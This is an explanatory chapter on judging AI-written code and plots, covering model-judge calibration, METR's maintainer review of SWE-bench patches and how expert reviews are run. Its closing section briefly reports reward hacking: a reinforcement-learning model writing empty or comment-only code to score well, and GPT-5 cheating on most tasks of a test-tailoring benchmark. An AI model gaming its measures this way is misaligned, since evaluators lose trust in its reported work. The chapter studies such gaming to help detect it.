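A script that reads the figure object finds only the faults its author thought to check for. A model judge can detect others, such as a legend that hides the bars, and it works with any plotting library. It is also cheap. *InteractScience* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge screenshots of interactive science demonstrations, and a full round of 597 judgements cost $8 to $10. How much to trust the scores depends on how the evaluator sets up the judge and how well the judge agrees with qualified people.

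### Setting up a judge

A judge can score each program separately or pick the better of two. Picking is often easier, but it doesn't show whether either program is good enough. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of models. Comparing every pair of 24 models takes 276 comparisons per task. The judge's choice may depend on which program comes first, so the evaluator should run each comparison twice, with the order swapped.

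The prompt can be general ("rate this chart from 1 to 5") or contain a rubric, a list of specific things to check. A rubric for the bar chart might include "each error bar extends 1 unit above and below its mean". Program B, the script with the wrong error bars, fails that item, but a judge with a general prompt could easily give its tidy chart full marks. A rubric can still miss errors its author didn't anticipate, as a test suite can.

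Chen and colleagues tested which information helps a judge most. People scored 30 of the generated demonstrations, and the judge scored the same ones with different inputs:

| What the judge received | Spearman correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Screenshot, reference picture and checklist | 0.88 |
| Screenshot and checklist | 0.82 |
| Screenshot only | 0.74 |
| Screenshot and reference picture | 0.38 |
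| Code only | 0.14 |

The checklist helped a great deal. A reference picture without a checklist was worse than no reference, probably because the judge relied on overall resemblance, as image-similarity measures do. One demonstration of a spring had a CLIP similarity of 0.83 to the reference but showed the spring incorrectly, and the judge with the checklist gave it 32 out of 100.

The exact gaps in the table are uncertain because the published p-values for the correlations of 0.88 and 0.74 are almost equal, which can't happen if both correlations come from the same number of ratings. A p-value is the chance of getting a correlation that strong by luck. Still, Vision2Code had a similar result, with criteria written for each dataset doing better than embedding similarity.

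A reference can also be wrong. *Code2Figure* (Kawada, Morita and colleagues, 2026) compared the method diagrams in 550 computer science papers with the code their authors released. In 31.5% of the papers, the diagram contradicted the code on at least one point. A judge that treats such a diagram as the correct answer will penalise accurate work.

The last choice is between one model and a jury, which averages the scores of several. Averaging cancels errors only if the models make different ones. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Aligned Multi-View Scripts for Universal Chart-to-Code Generation*, had three annotators rate 300 charts that a model had reproduced in Python, R or LaTeX. The Pearson correlation with the annotators' average was 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.70 for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. The two models' correlation with each other was higher, at 0.87. If an evaluator put both sets of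 scores on the same scale and averaged them, the correlation with people would be

(0.739 + 0.698) / √(2 + 2 × 0.873) = 0.742

This is barely better than GPT-4o alone. The two judges in Aggarwal and Hu's study of overly strict tests had a similar problem, since both missed the same seven tasks.

FigCodeBench's jury of three models did better, with a correlation of 0.83. But the figures and raters were different, so this doesn't show that the jury was better than its best member.

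A jury can also protect against a model that favours its own work, though Chen and colleagues' data show little sign of this. When GPT-5 replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the average score rose by 2.7 points out of 100 for GPT-5's own demonstrations and by 2.6 for Gemini's.

### AstroVisBench: checking the variables, then the plot

*ASTROVISBENCH* (Joseph, Husain and colleagues, 2025) tests both the calculation behind a scientific plot and the plot itself. Its 864 tasks come from 110 tutorial notebooks (documents that combine text, code and figures) from two American astronomy institutes. In half the tasks, a model has to process data, for example by filtering a catalogue of stars, and in the other half it has to plot the result. For the plotting tasks, the model receives the correct processing code, so an earlier mistake can't spoil the plot.

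The processing check covers the variables that the plotting code will need, of which there are about 2.5 per task. The evaluators run the generated code and the original, then compare the values:

VIscore = needed variables with the correct value / all needed variables

If a plot needs three variables and the generated code gets two right, the score is 0.67. For the bar chart, this check would catch Program B because `error` is 2 instead of 1. The check skips a few kinds of Python object that can't be saved to a file.

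OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest VIscore of eight models, at 0.694, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.600. But 51% of o3-mini's processing code crashed, so its score can't count crashes as zeros. If crashes did count as zeros, Gemini would lead 0.42 to 0.34, because only 31% of its code crashed.

For the plots, five astronomers with doctorates rated 270 generated pictures, two for each of 135 tasks. They put each one into one of three categories:

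- **no error:** it conveys the same key information as the original
- **minor error:** small changes to the code, or a clearer request, would fix it
- **major error:** it conveys very different information

All five astronomers rated the 60 plots from 30 of the tasks. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.53. The Spearman correlation between pairs of astronomers averaged 0.69. When two plots for the same task fell into the same category, the astronomers also said which they preferred, and kappa for these choices was 0.44.

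Joseph and colleagues then tried five models as judges on the 60 shared plots. Each judge received the request and both versions of the code and plot, and returned a category with a short reason. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, reaching a Spearman correlation of 0.82 with the astronomers' average rating. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku had a correlation of 0.75 with the average rating but only 0.59 with the majority category.

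The judge's 0.82 looks better than the astronomers' 0.69, but the comparison is unfair, because an average of five ratings is steadier than a single rating. If r is the typical correlation between two raters, a further rater of the same quality should correlate with the average of k raters at about

r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × r) = 0.69 × √5 / √(1 + 4 × 0.69) = 0.80

The judge therefore did about as well as a sixth astronomer would have. Because the sample had only 60 plots, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.7 to 0.9. The estimate is also slightly optimistic because Joseph and colleagues used the same plots to choose the best of five judges and to measure its performance.

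A more serious problem is that the two definitions of the categories can conflict. Program B's error is minor by the first definition, because changing one line fixes it, and major by the other, because the chart no longer shows a clear difference between the doses. In one published example, a script used the right data but the wrong coordinate transformation, so a map of a sky survey was off-centre. The astronomer called this minor because the key information was still there. It would be clearer to define severity only by what a reader would wrongly conclude, and to record the effort needed to fix the code separately.

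Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged Gemini 2.5 Pro's plots error-free in 15.7% of the plotting tasks, the best result of the eight models. The plots had minor errors in another 25.9% of tasks and major errors in 28.5%, and the code crashed in most of the rest. All eight models are well behind the best current models.

### How judges misread pictures

The correlations from these studies don't allow a ranking of the judges:

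| Study | Judge | Human ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| InteractScience | Gemini 2.5 Pro with reference and checklist | 30 demonstrations | 0.88 (Spearman) |
| FigCodeBench | jury of three models | 1,000 figure pairs | 0.83 (Pearson) |
| AstroVisBench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 plots | 0.82 (Spearman) |
| Zhang and Liao | GPT-4o | 300 charts | 0.74 (Pearson) |

A correlation tends to be higher when the sample ranges from terrible to excellent, because large differences are easy to see. All of Zhang and Liao's charts came from a single model, which may have made their judge's task harder.

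The individual mistakes are more informative. Chen and colleagues inspected 200 of their judge's decisions and found fewer than 5% wrong. They list five kinds of failure:

- misreading axis values or parameter labels
- treating a different colour or line thickness as a scientific error
- overlooking the correct parts of a crowded screenshot
- penalising a valid alternative layout
- misjudging an animation from a still picture

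If the judge misreads an axis, Program B could pass. Program A, which draws correct bars in orange, could lose points for its colour. The 5% is also a share of all decisions, so it doesn't measure what share of actual errors the judge missed.

*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-4o with human annotators as judges of written descriptions of scientific figures instead of plots. Both marked the same 120 descriptions for errors, and GPT-4o's scores averaged 15 points lower out of 100. GPT-4o flagged accuracy errors in all 90 descriptions where people found them. But it flagged 118 of the 120 overall, so catching all 90 is little evidence that it can tell accurate descriptions from inaccurate ones.

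GPT-4o was much worse at identifying particular faults. People marked 30 descriptions as containing invented content, and GPT-4o marked only two of these. It flagged 79 descriptions for not stating the chart's purpose, while people flagged one. GPT-4o was therefore too strict overall and still missed most of the errors that would mislead a reader.

Vision-language models may also answer questions about details they can't make out. Oamen and colleagues blurred a label that a reader could not work out from the rest of the figure, then asked models to read it. GPT-5.2 gave a specific answer in 96% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed uncertainty in 71%. An error bar only a pixel or two wide may cause the same problem, so an evaluator should give the judge an enlarged picture and allow the answer "cannot tell".

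Text can also mislead a judge. When the researchers put false claims into figure captions, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the picture instead of the caption for 89% of the claims they addressed. Phi-4 Multimodal, a small model, did so for only 5%. Program B's axis label, "Mean ± standard error", is a false claim of this kind.

### How judges and developers differ on code

In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested how well 13 judges could predict which of two model answers a developer had picked during their own work. They used about 500 choices from each of three settings: completing code as the developer types, editing selected code on request, and answering programming questions in a chat. The judges saw every pair in both orders.

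The table shows how often three of the judges were right when they gave the same verdict in both orders. The number in brackets is the share of pairs on which each judge's verdict was the same in both orders.

| | Completion | Edit | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% (82%) | 54% (72%) | 65% (81%) |
| GPT-5 | 63% (86%) | 53% (76%) | 62% (83%) |
| Atla Selene 1 Mini | 59% (64%) | 52% (61%) | 64% (30%) |
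| Human annotators | 83% | 67% | 70% |

The shares in brackets are each judge's overall accuracy divided by its accuracy on consistent pairs. This assumes the overall figure counts a changed verdict as wrong, which would explain why some judges scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its verdict in roughly a fifth of the completion and chat pairs when the order was reversed. Atla Selene 1 Mini, a model trained specifically for judging, did so in most of the chat pairs.

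Even on consistent pairs, the best of the thirteen judges was only 18 points above guessing for completions, 6 for edits and 17 for chat. People predicted the developers' choices better, but the human figures come from 30 pairs per setting and have a standard error of 7 to 9 points. The human advantage is fairly convincing for completions, but the gap in chat between people (70%) and the best judge (67%) could easily be due to chance.

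To find out what influenced the judges' choices, Mittal and colleagues had a language model compare the answers in each pair on criteria such as clarity and error handling. They then fitted one statistical model to the developers' choices and one to each judge's, and compared the weights on each criterion. The weights differed significantly for eight criteria. In chat, the judges tended to choose answers with longer explanations of the code, while developers tended to choose shorter ones. The judges also gave too little weight to details specific to the developer's problem. For completions, the judges put more weight than developers did on whether the code was functionally sound, and less on whether it was clear and explicit.

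Developers do not always choose the better program. Someone in a hurry may take the shorter answer and overlook a bug, so the language-model judges may be right in some of the cases where they disagree with developers. Tests are a better standard for correctness than the judgments of developers or models.

Like order and length, variable names and comments could affect a judge's score for correctness, though they should not. An evaluator can check for this by changing only the names or comments, confirming that the program's output stays the same, and asking for a new score. In Program B, for example, the evaluator could rename `error` to `standard_error` and add the comment "standard error of the mean". The error bars would still be twice as long as they should be, so any rise in the score would be a bias. Names and comments do matter for readability, but a comment that merely repeats the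 code should not raise the readability score.

### Why a high correlation can hide serious errors

Correlation gives every plot the same weight, although one chart with wrong data can do more harm than many with an awkward layout. Suppose people and a judge rate 100 plots from 1 to 5. Five of the plots look excellent but contain a serious data error, which the judge never notices:

| Plots | Number | People's ratings | Judge's ratings |
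|---|---|---|---|
| Correct data, poor to excellent presentation | 95 | 19 plots at each rating from 1 to 5 | the same |
| Serious data error, excellent presentation | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The judge misses every serious error, yet the Pearson correlation is 0.82 and the Spearman correlation is 0.81, about the same as those for AstroVisBench and FigCodeBench. The judges in those studies may be much better at finding serious errors, but the correlations aren't enough to tell.

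An evaluator therefore also needs the detection rate, the share of seriously wrong plots that the judge flags. Five such plots are too few to estimate it, because a judge that catches only 55% of them still has a 5% chance of catching all five (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

The evaluator can easily create more examples by planting known errors in correct scripts, such as a missing division by √n or two swapped group labels. If the judge flags all of 60 planted errors, its detection rate for errors of that kind is probably at least 95%, since a judge with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of flagging all 60. Planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own, so the sample should include some real ones too.

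False alarms also matter, because someone has to check every plot the judge flags. Suppose 5% of plots have a serious error, and the judge flags 80% of those and 10% of the others. Out of 100 plots, it will flag about 4 with a serious error and 9 or 10 without one.

### Calibrating a judge against people

Calibration starts with a sample that includes work from every model in the evaluation. At least two qualified people should rate it independently, using the same information the judge will have. If they disagree often, the criteria probably need to be clearer before a model applies them. The evaluator can then use half of the sample to choose the judge and its prompt, and the other half to measure its accuracy. Keeping the halves separate avoids the upward bias in AstroVisBench's 0.82.

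The judge's average score also needs checking, because correlation is unaffected by a constant difference between the judge's scores and people's. In CoReEval, models rated far more code as readable than people did. Adding the average difference to every judge score can correct this, but only if the difference is similar for all the models being judged. In Oamen and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's scores were 25.6 points too low for GPT-5.2's descriptions and 9.4 points too low for those of Gemma 3, a weaker model. Adding the average of 15 points would leave GPT-5.2 about 11 points too low and Gemma about 6 too high, so the gap between them would still be wrong by 16 points.

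Oamen and colleagues write that these differences did not change the ranking of models. But the Spearman correlation between the human and automatic rankings of the four models was 0.80, which means that two neighbouring models swapped places.

A judge may also give the same chart different scores on different runs. When Zhang and Liao ran GPT-4o five times on 1,000 charts per language, the average scores had a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.08 points out of 100, but averaging hides most of the variation in single scores. If the variation is independent from chart to chart, a standard deviation of 0.07 for the average corresponds to about 2 points for each chart (0.07 × √1,000). That variation is small, but it could change which of two similar charts scores higher.

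Results for one kind of picture may not apply to another. In InteractScience, the judge's correlation with human judgments ranged from 0.69 for computer science to 0.96 for chemistry. These figures are very rough because they come from only 30 demonstrations across five subjects, but they are a reason to calibrate the judge on the type of plot it will score. A new judge model also needs its own calibration. If the judge was also used to train the model that wrote the code or to select that model's output, the judge's score is no longer independent evidence.

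### Tasks on which judges match people

Judges have done best on narrow questions answerable by looking at the picture. Kawada and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and 22 machine-learning researchers assess diagrams of research methods that five systems had generated for 11 papers. Neither Claude nor the researchers saw a diagram's code or knew which system had drawn it.

| Task | Judge and person agreed | Two people agreed |
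|---|---|---|
| Answer a four-option question about the diagram | 91% | 84% |
| Decide whether the diagram meets a checklist item | 86% | 85% |
| Choose the more readable or attractive of two diagrams, or call a tie | 78% | 78% |

On the four-option questions, the judge agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other. This can happen if the judge makes fewer mistakes than people do. For example, if each person answers 92% of the questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, two people will agree about 85% of the time, while a judge that is always right will agree with each of them 92% of the time. The published figures are very close to these percentages.

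The agreement concerns what the diagrams show, not whether they match the code, and reading a method diagram doesn't require exact values. But an evaluator can use the same approach for a data chart by asking about one visible fact at a time. For the bar chart, the judge could answer "Do the error bars for the low dose and the high dose overlap?" without knowing the right answer. These error bars overlap in Program B's chart but not in the reference chart or Program A's.

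## What expert reviewers catch

Evaluators calibrate model judges against human experts, so they need to know what the experts notice and how often the experts are wrong. For code, the most relevant experts are a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into its main version. Maintainers reject many AI-written patches that pass the tests, but they also reject some human patches that their projects once merged.

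### METR's study with project maintainers

The best evidence comes from METR's March 2026 study, in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx and one the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and the other 31 appear to be failed patches that METR added as a separate check. The maintainers also reviewed a random sample of 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged.

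METR did not tell the maintainers who wrote each patch, only that some came from people. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally do, and accepted each patch or requested changes. They also gave their main reason for requesting changes and estimated how close the patch was to being acceptable. METR made allowances for the models by removing stray debugging files and asking the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

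Each maintainer saw several patches for the same issue, so an early one could have affected their view of later ones. METR therefore sent out the patches in waves that contained each issue at most once. The acceptance rate hardly changed from one wave to the next (up 1.6 percentage points per wave, with a standard error of 3.7).

### Adjusting for the golden baseline

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR calls this rate the golden baseline and uses it to correct the models' results:

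adjusted acceptance = acceptance of AI patches / acceptance of known-good human patches

Model scores are adjusted by dividing them by 68%, the share of human patches that maintainers accept. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34/68 = 50%. The test scores aren't adjusted because every human patch passes the tests.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers accepted a patch on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. Maintainers thus accepted about 39% of the patches that passed the tests. Dividing by 68% raises this to 58%, so maintainers would not merge about 42% of the passing patches, which METR rounds to "roughly half".

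The standard error of 2.7 points leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline. With only 47 human patches, the 68% baseline has a standard error of almost 7 points. Including this uncertainty raises the standard error of the gap to about 4 points, which is still small compared with the 24-point gap.

The gap also varied by project. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx, and 43 for pytest. The pytest project may have higher standards, or its one reviewer may be unusually strict. Distinguishing between these explanations would require reviews from a second pytest maintainer.

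METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, which can't be entirely right because some correct fixes fail the benchmark's tests. In the separate check of 31 failed patches for 27 issues, the maintainers found a valid patch for only one issue, and correcting for this rate changed the results little. But one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, and METR did not choose these patches at random, so the real gap may be somewhat smaller.

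### Reasons for rejection

METR sorted the rejections into three main groups. The most serious was "core functionality", where the patch did not fix the issue or contained a bug. In the other two groups, the patch broke other code or had poor code quality, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A few rejections had no recorded reason.

The table also includes METR's estimates of each model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time.

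| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min | Fewest patches passed the tests |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min | Far more accepted than for 3.5, but also more rejected for core functionality |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min | Little rise in acceptance over 3.7; fewer test failures, more rejections for code quality alone |
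| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min | Much weaker code quality than the Claude models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min | Better code quality than Opus 4 |

GPT-5 was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4 on the tests but behind it in the maintainers' judgment. The time horizons are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, so METR had to extrapolate. The large gap between the two columns is more reliable than any single number in them.

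Besides code-quality problems, the maintainers judged that some patches did not fix the issue despite passing every test. Their objections went beyond small details. Even when METR also counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, the adjusted scores were only about half the test scores.

### How far the result carries over to current models

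All the patches came from one agent set-up. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and thinks that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers worked without the automated checks that normally run on a proposed change, because METR had restored old versions of the projects.

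The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. Its successors score up to 97% on SWE-bench Verified, and subtracting 24 points to estimate their scores from maintainers would be a guess. The trend in METR's data is too uncertain to help much. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and for scikit-learn the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores.

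As of November 16, 2026, METR's *Notes*, a list of its informal research updates, contained no repeat of the study with newer models. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks and grading criteria for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are "blockers", which a patch must meet for the maintainer to consider merging it. A patch that fails any blocker scores 0, and other patches get a weighted share of the remaining points.

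In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version released in October, ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra second with 42.8%. A patch that clears the blockers can still lose points, so these scores are not acceptance rates. Opus 5.5 must have cleared the blockers in at least 45.5% of its attempts, and probably in more. Tests and a model judge apply the criteria without a maintainer seeing the patches, so a fault that the criteria don't mention doesn't lower the score. The scores suggest that newer models still often fall short of maintainers' standards on hard tasks, but they can't show whether the gap on SWE-bench Verified has closed.

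### An earlier comparison on larger tasks

SWE-bench Verified is also a favourable case, because the human patches in METR's sample change only about 17 lines on average. METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 tasks whose human solutions averaged over 500 lines. Fifteen come from the JavaScript library stdlib and three from the Python testing library Hypothesis. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to complete each task.

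Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the hidden tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt for each of 15 tasks and found none that a maintainer could merge unchanged. They checked each for five kinds of problem:

| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
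| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-checker or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Apart from problems with the core function, the attempts that passed the tests had about as many problems as those that failed. Every attempt had at least three of the five kinds of problem. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish an attempt that had passed, about a third of the time a developer had taken to do the whole task.

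This evidence is weaker than the later study's. Only four of the reviewed attempts had passed the tests, and even if half of all such attempts were acceptable, all four would be unacceptable about 6% of the time. The reviewers were not maintainers, knew that a model had written the code and did not review any human patches under the same conditions. The two projects also have unusually strict rules on tests and documentation.

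### When developers and automatic scores disagree

Both METR studies concern changes to existing projects, but *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* (Szych and Schwerk, 2026) had models build a Python program from scratch. The program compares the DNA of several species, draws their evolutionary tree and groups similar species. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4 each made three attempts, following the same 14 prompts. Seven of the nine programs did not run at first, so Szych and Schwerk fixed the obvious errors before running seven tests and SonarQube.

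They then published one program per model and asked developers to review the programs, but only ten people answered. In a questionnaire, respondents rated 14 statements about structure, comments and ease of use, such as whether the functions would be easy to modify, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". At the end, they chose the program they would prefer to work on.

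| Program reviewed | Tests passed (of 7) | SonarQube findings | Estimated time to fix findings | Developers who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 6 | 27 min | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 6 | 64 min | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 11 | 41 min | 6 |

Szych and Schwerk stress that DeepSeek got better automatic scores while the developers preferred Claude. But the developers split six to four, which is weak evidence of a preference. If all ten had chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least that uneven would occur 75% of the time.

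The result for GPT-4.1 is more convincing. Its program passed twice as many tests as Claude's, yet nobody chose it. Respondents complained of poor comments, missing documentation, a chaotic structure and hard-coded values where a user would need settings. SonarQube gave all nine programs its top grade, A, for security, reliability and maintainability, so the grades didn't distinguish them. SonarQube's estimated repair time was more informative, since it was longest for the GPT-4.1 program.

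The choice of programs may have made GPT-4.1 look worse. Szych and Schwerk's rule was to use each model's attempt that passed the most tests and to settle ties by quality. GPT-4.1's first attempt passed as many tests as the one they used, had half as many findings, and ran without repairs. For Claude, another attempt passed one more test than the one they used. The results therefore describe the three chosen programs better than the three models. Szych and Schwerk had also written a reference program by hand. Including it in the questionnaire would have shown how the developers rated competent human work.

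### What else could have found these faults

Expert time is expensive, so it makes sense to have experts look only for what cheaper methods can't find. A style checker finds formatting errors in seconds, and static tools can also help with excess length. One of the stdlib tasks in METR's earlier comparison was a function that extracts part of a text by visible characters, so that an emoji counts as one. Claude's version passed all 26 tests but had 63 lines of code, compared with 41 in the human version. One of its conditions can never be true, because it checks whether a number that is at least 1 equals 0. A reviewer can use a line count to decide where to look, though it can't establish that 63 lines are too many.

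Tests should catch broken behaviour. In a Hypothesis task, Claude's code for generating example values of a named type ignored any rule the user had registered for that type, and the project's tests caught the error. Many benchmark tests are less thorough. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examines SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks similar to those in SWE-bench, and identifies 484 patches that passed the tests but were wrong. Extra tests rejected 264 of them, or 55%. Better tests could probably have caught more, because the researchers kept a new test only if it accepted the other passing patches not found to be wrong. Many tasks had no such patch apart from the original fix, so the researchers could not add a test for them.

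Reviewers need to know the project to catch the remaining faults. In the emoji task, Claude wrote its own code to count the characters, although stdlib already has a function for this. Another stdlib task asked for a function that applies an operation to every element of a list. Claude's version skips empty positions and returns the list, while the human version does neither. The tests don't check either difference, and METR's reviewer could not tell which behaviour was right, though a stdlib maintainer could probably have settled it quickly.

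Lu and colleagues give an example from a C++ project where the task was to create a function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for every warning. For a warning of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function only for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line will go there. The maintainer made this a blocker.

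Once a maintainer has written such a rule, a machine can often check it. FrontierCode runs the model's own tests on the old code, where they should fail, and checks the files a patch changes against a list of permitted ones. A model judge applies the rules about style and design. So experts are most useful for deciding what to check, and a fault found in one review can become an automatic check in the next.

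### Reviewing the two bar charts

A scientist who sees Program B's chart without the script or the data would probably accept it, because the chart doesn't show the standard deviation or the number of measurements.

Simpler checks also help here. Program B still imports `math` but no longer uses it, which Pylint would report. The unused import is only a clue, because it doesn't show that the chart is wrong. Reading the error-bar lengths from the figure object does show whether the chart is wrong.

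A scientist can also question the reference solution. Suppose the four measurements in each group are repeated readings of a single sample. Their spread then reflects the instrument's precision but little of the variation between samples, and dividing by √4 makes the result look more certain than it is. Program A and the reference would both be misleading, and comparing them could not reveal the problem.

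A strict reviewer might reject B for its error bars and A because orange doesn't match the paper's other figures. Unless the reviewer also records the reason for each rejection and how serious it is, the two programs get the same result.

### Experts make mistakes in both directions

The maintainers in METR's 2026 study rejected 32% of the human-written patches that their own projects had merged. Some of these rejections were a matter of taste. About 85% of the human-written patches received a progress rating of at least 80%, so reviewers considered at least half of the rejected ones nearly finished. The astronomers who rated plots and the programmers who rated readability had similar disagreements.

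Some of the rejections may have been right, since a merged patch is not necessarily good. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged. Cognition reports that its reviews often found unusual cases that the original code handled wrongly, including one security hole.

Experts also accept bad work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studies changes in which coding agents tried to make software faster. Of the 30 merged changes it measured, 18 delivered the improvement, while 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Of the 28 merged fixes with checkable tests, 17 came with tests that also passed on the old, slow code, so those tests gave the maintainers no evidence that the change worked.

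METR's adjustment corrects only for wrongly rejected patches. If reviewers also accept some bad ones, the estimate needs another term. With a for the acceptance rate of the AI patches, s for that of known-good patches and f for that of known-bad ones,

share of good patches = (a − f) / (s − f)

When f is 0, this is METR's formula, and acceptance rates of 34% and 68% give 34/68, or 50%. If reviewers accept 10% of bad patches, the result falls to (34 − 10)/(68 − 10), or 41%. METR had no known-bad patches to measure f, so its adjusted scores may overstate how well the models did. The formula also assumes that reviewers are as likely to misjudge an AI patch as a human one.

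### How to run an expert review

Reviewers should be people who could approve the work in practice, such as maintainers for a patch or scientists in the field for a chart. They need the request, the code, the output and the results of the usual automated checks. Without those results, they spend time on faults the checks have already found.

**Blinding.** The evaluator removes model names, commit messages and leftover files that reveal the author, and mixes human and AI work in random order. This may not be enough, as METR acknowledges that its maintainers could have recognised AI habits or remembered a merged patch. If they accepted human patches because they recognised them, the golden baseline is too high and the models' adjusted scores are too low. Human patches the reviewers have never seen are therefore safer controls than well-known old ones. Asking reviewers afterwards to guess who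 wrote each patch shows how well the blinding worked.

**Overlapping assignments.** Some patches need two independent reviewers, as in the calibration of a model judge. METR's two scikit-learn maintainers reviewed different patches, so we can't tell whether they would have agreed. Overlap also helps explain why reviewers reject known-good work. If each reviewer rejects 32% of good patches at random, two reviewers will agree on only 56% of the good patches (0.68² + 0.32²). If the rejected patches have real faults that both reviewers notice, they will agree on nearly all the good patches. When the errors are random, a majority vote of three reviewers raises the acceptance of good patches from 68% to 76%.

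The review form should ask for a decision, every serious problem, the severity of each and the reviewer's confidence. METR's 2026 form recorded only the main reason for a decision, although every attempt in the earlier comparison had at least three kinds of problem. A model that fixes the main problem may still fail because of another. The form also needs space for free comments. Szych and Schwerk's questionnaire had no statement about hard-coded values, so they learned about these only because respondents mentioned them unprompted.

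Each reviewer should get some known-good and known-bad patches as controls, without knowing which are which. DashBench, DoorDash's test of AI code reviewers, uses harmless changes with almost no real faults and changes that DoorDash engineers later had to undo or urgently repair. The same mix would work for human reviewers. More controls make the estimated acceptance rate more precise. With 47 known-good patches and a 68% acceptance rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%. With 100 patches, it would still extend about 9 points either way.

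Public records of merged and rejected changes are a free alternative, but those outcomes depend on more than code quality. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) closely examines 717 of 9,799 changes by coding agents that people had reviewed. Only 35.7% of the rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent, while 31.2% came from constraints in the project's workflow and 33.1% had no visible reason. Of the merged changes, 15.4% had needed feedback or direct edits from a reviewer, so a merge doesn't show that the agent's first version was acceptable.

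If an agent can revise its work, the evaluator can send it the reviewer's comments and ask for a new version. The number of rounds and the reviewer's total time then show how much human work a patch still needs. This is closer to normal practice than a single verdict, and it distinguishes a patch that lacks a line of documentation from one that someone has to rewrite.

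## Combining measures and guarding against gaming

Experts can't review every program, so most evaluations combine a little expert review with a lot of automatic measurement. Automatic measures become less trustworthy once someone uses them to train a model, choose between its answers or tell it what to fix, because a high score may then show only that the code suits the measure.

### When a measure becomes the target

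Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, and it arises even if nobody cheats. Suppose an evaluator generates 16 programs and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the winner's score is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Its quality rises by less:

expected gain in quality = r × 1.77 standard deviations

where r is the correlation between score and quality. With a correlation of 0.5, the score overstates the improvement by a factor of two. The formula also assumes that the correlation holds among the highest scores, and with code it often doesn't, because a program that does almost nothing can have the best score of all.

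Kadam lists several cases from the literature. Effectively empty output had a perfect Maintainability Index and no code smells. A model trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, learned to write empty code or only comments when the reward measured only quality. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in a benchmark designed to detect programs tailored to particular tests. In a user study, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that satisfied the analyser CodeQL. Some of those rejections may reflect strict reviewers, since METR's maintainers also rejected 32% of human-written patches.

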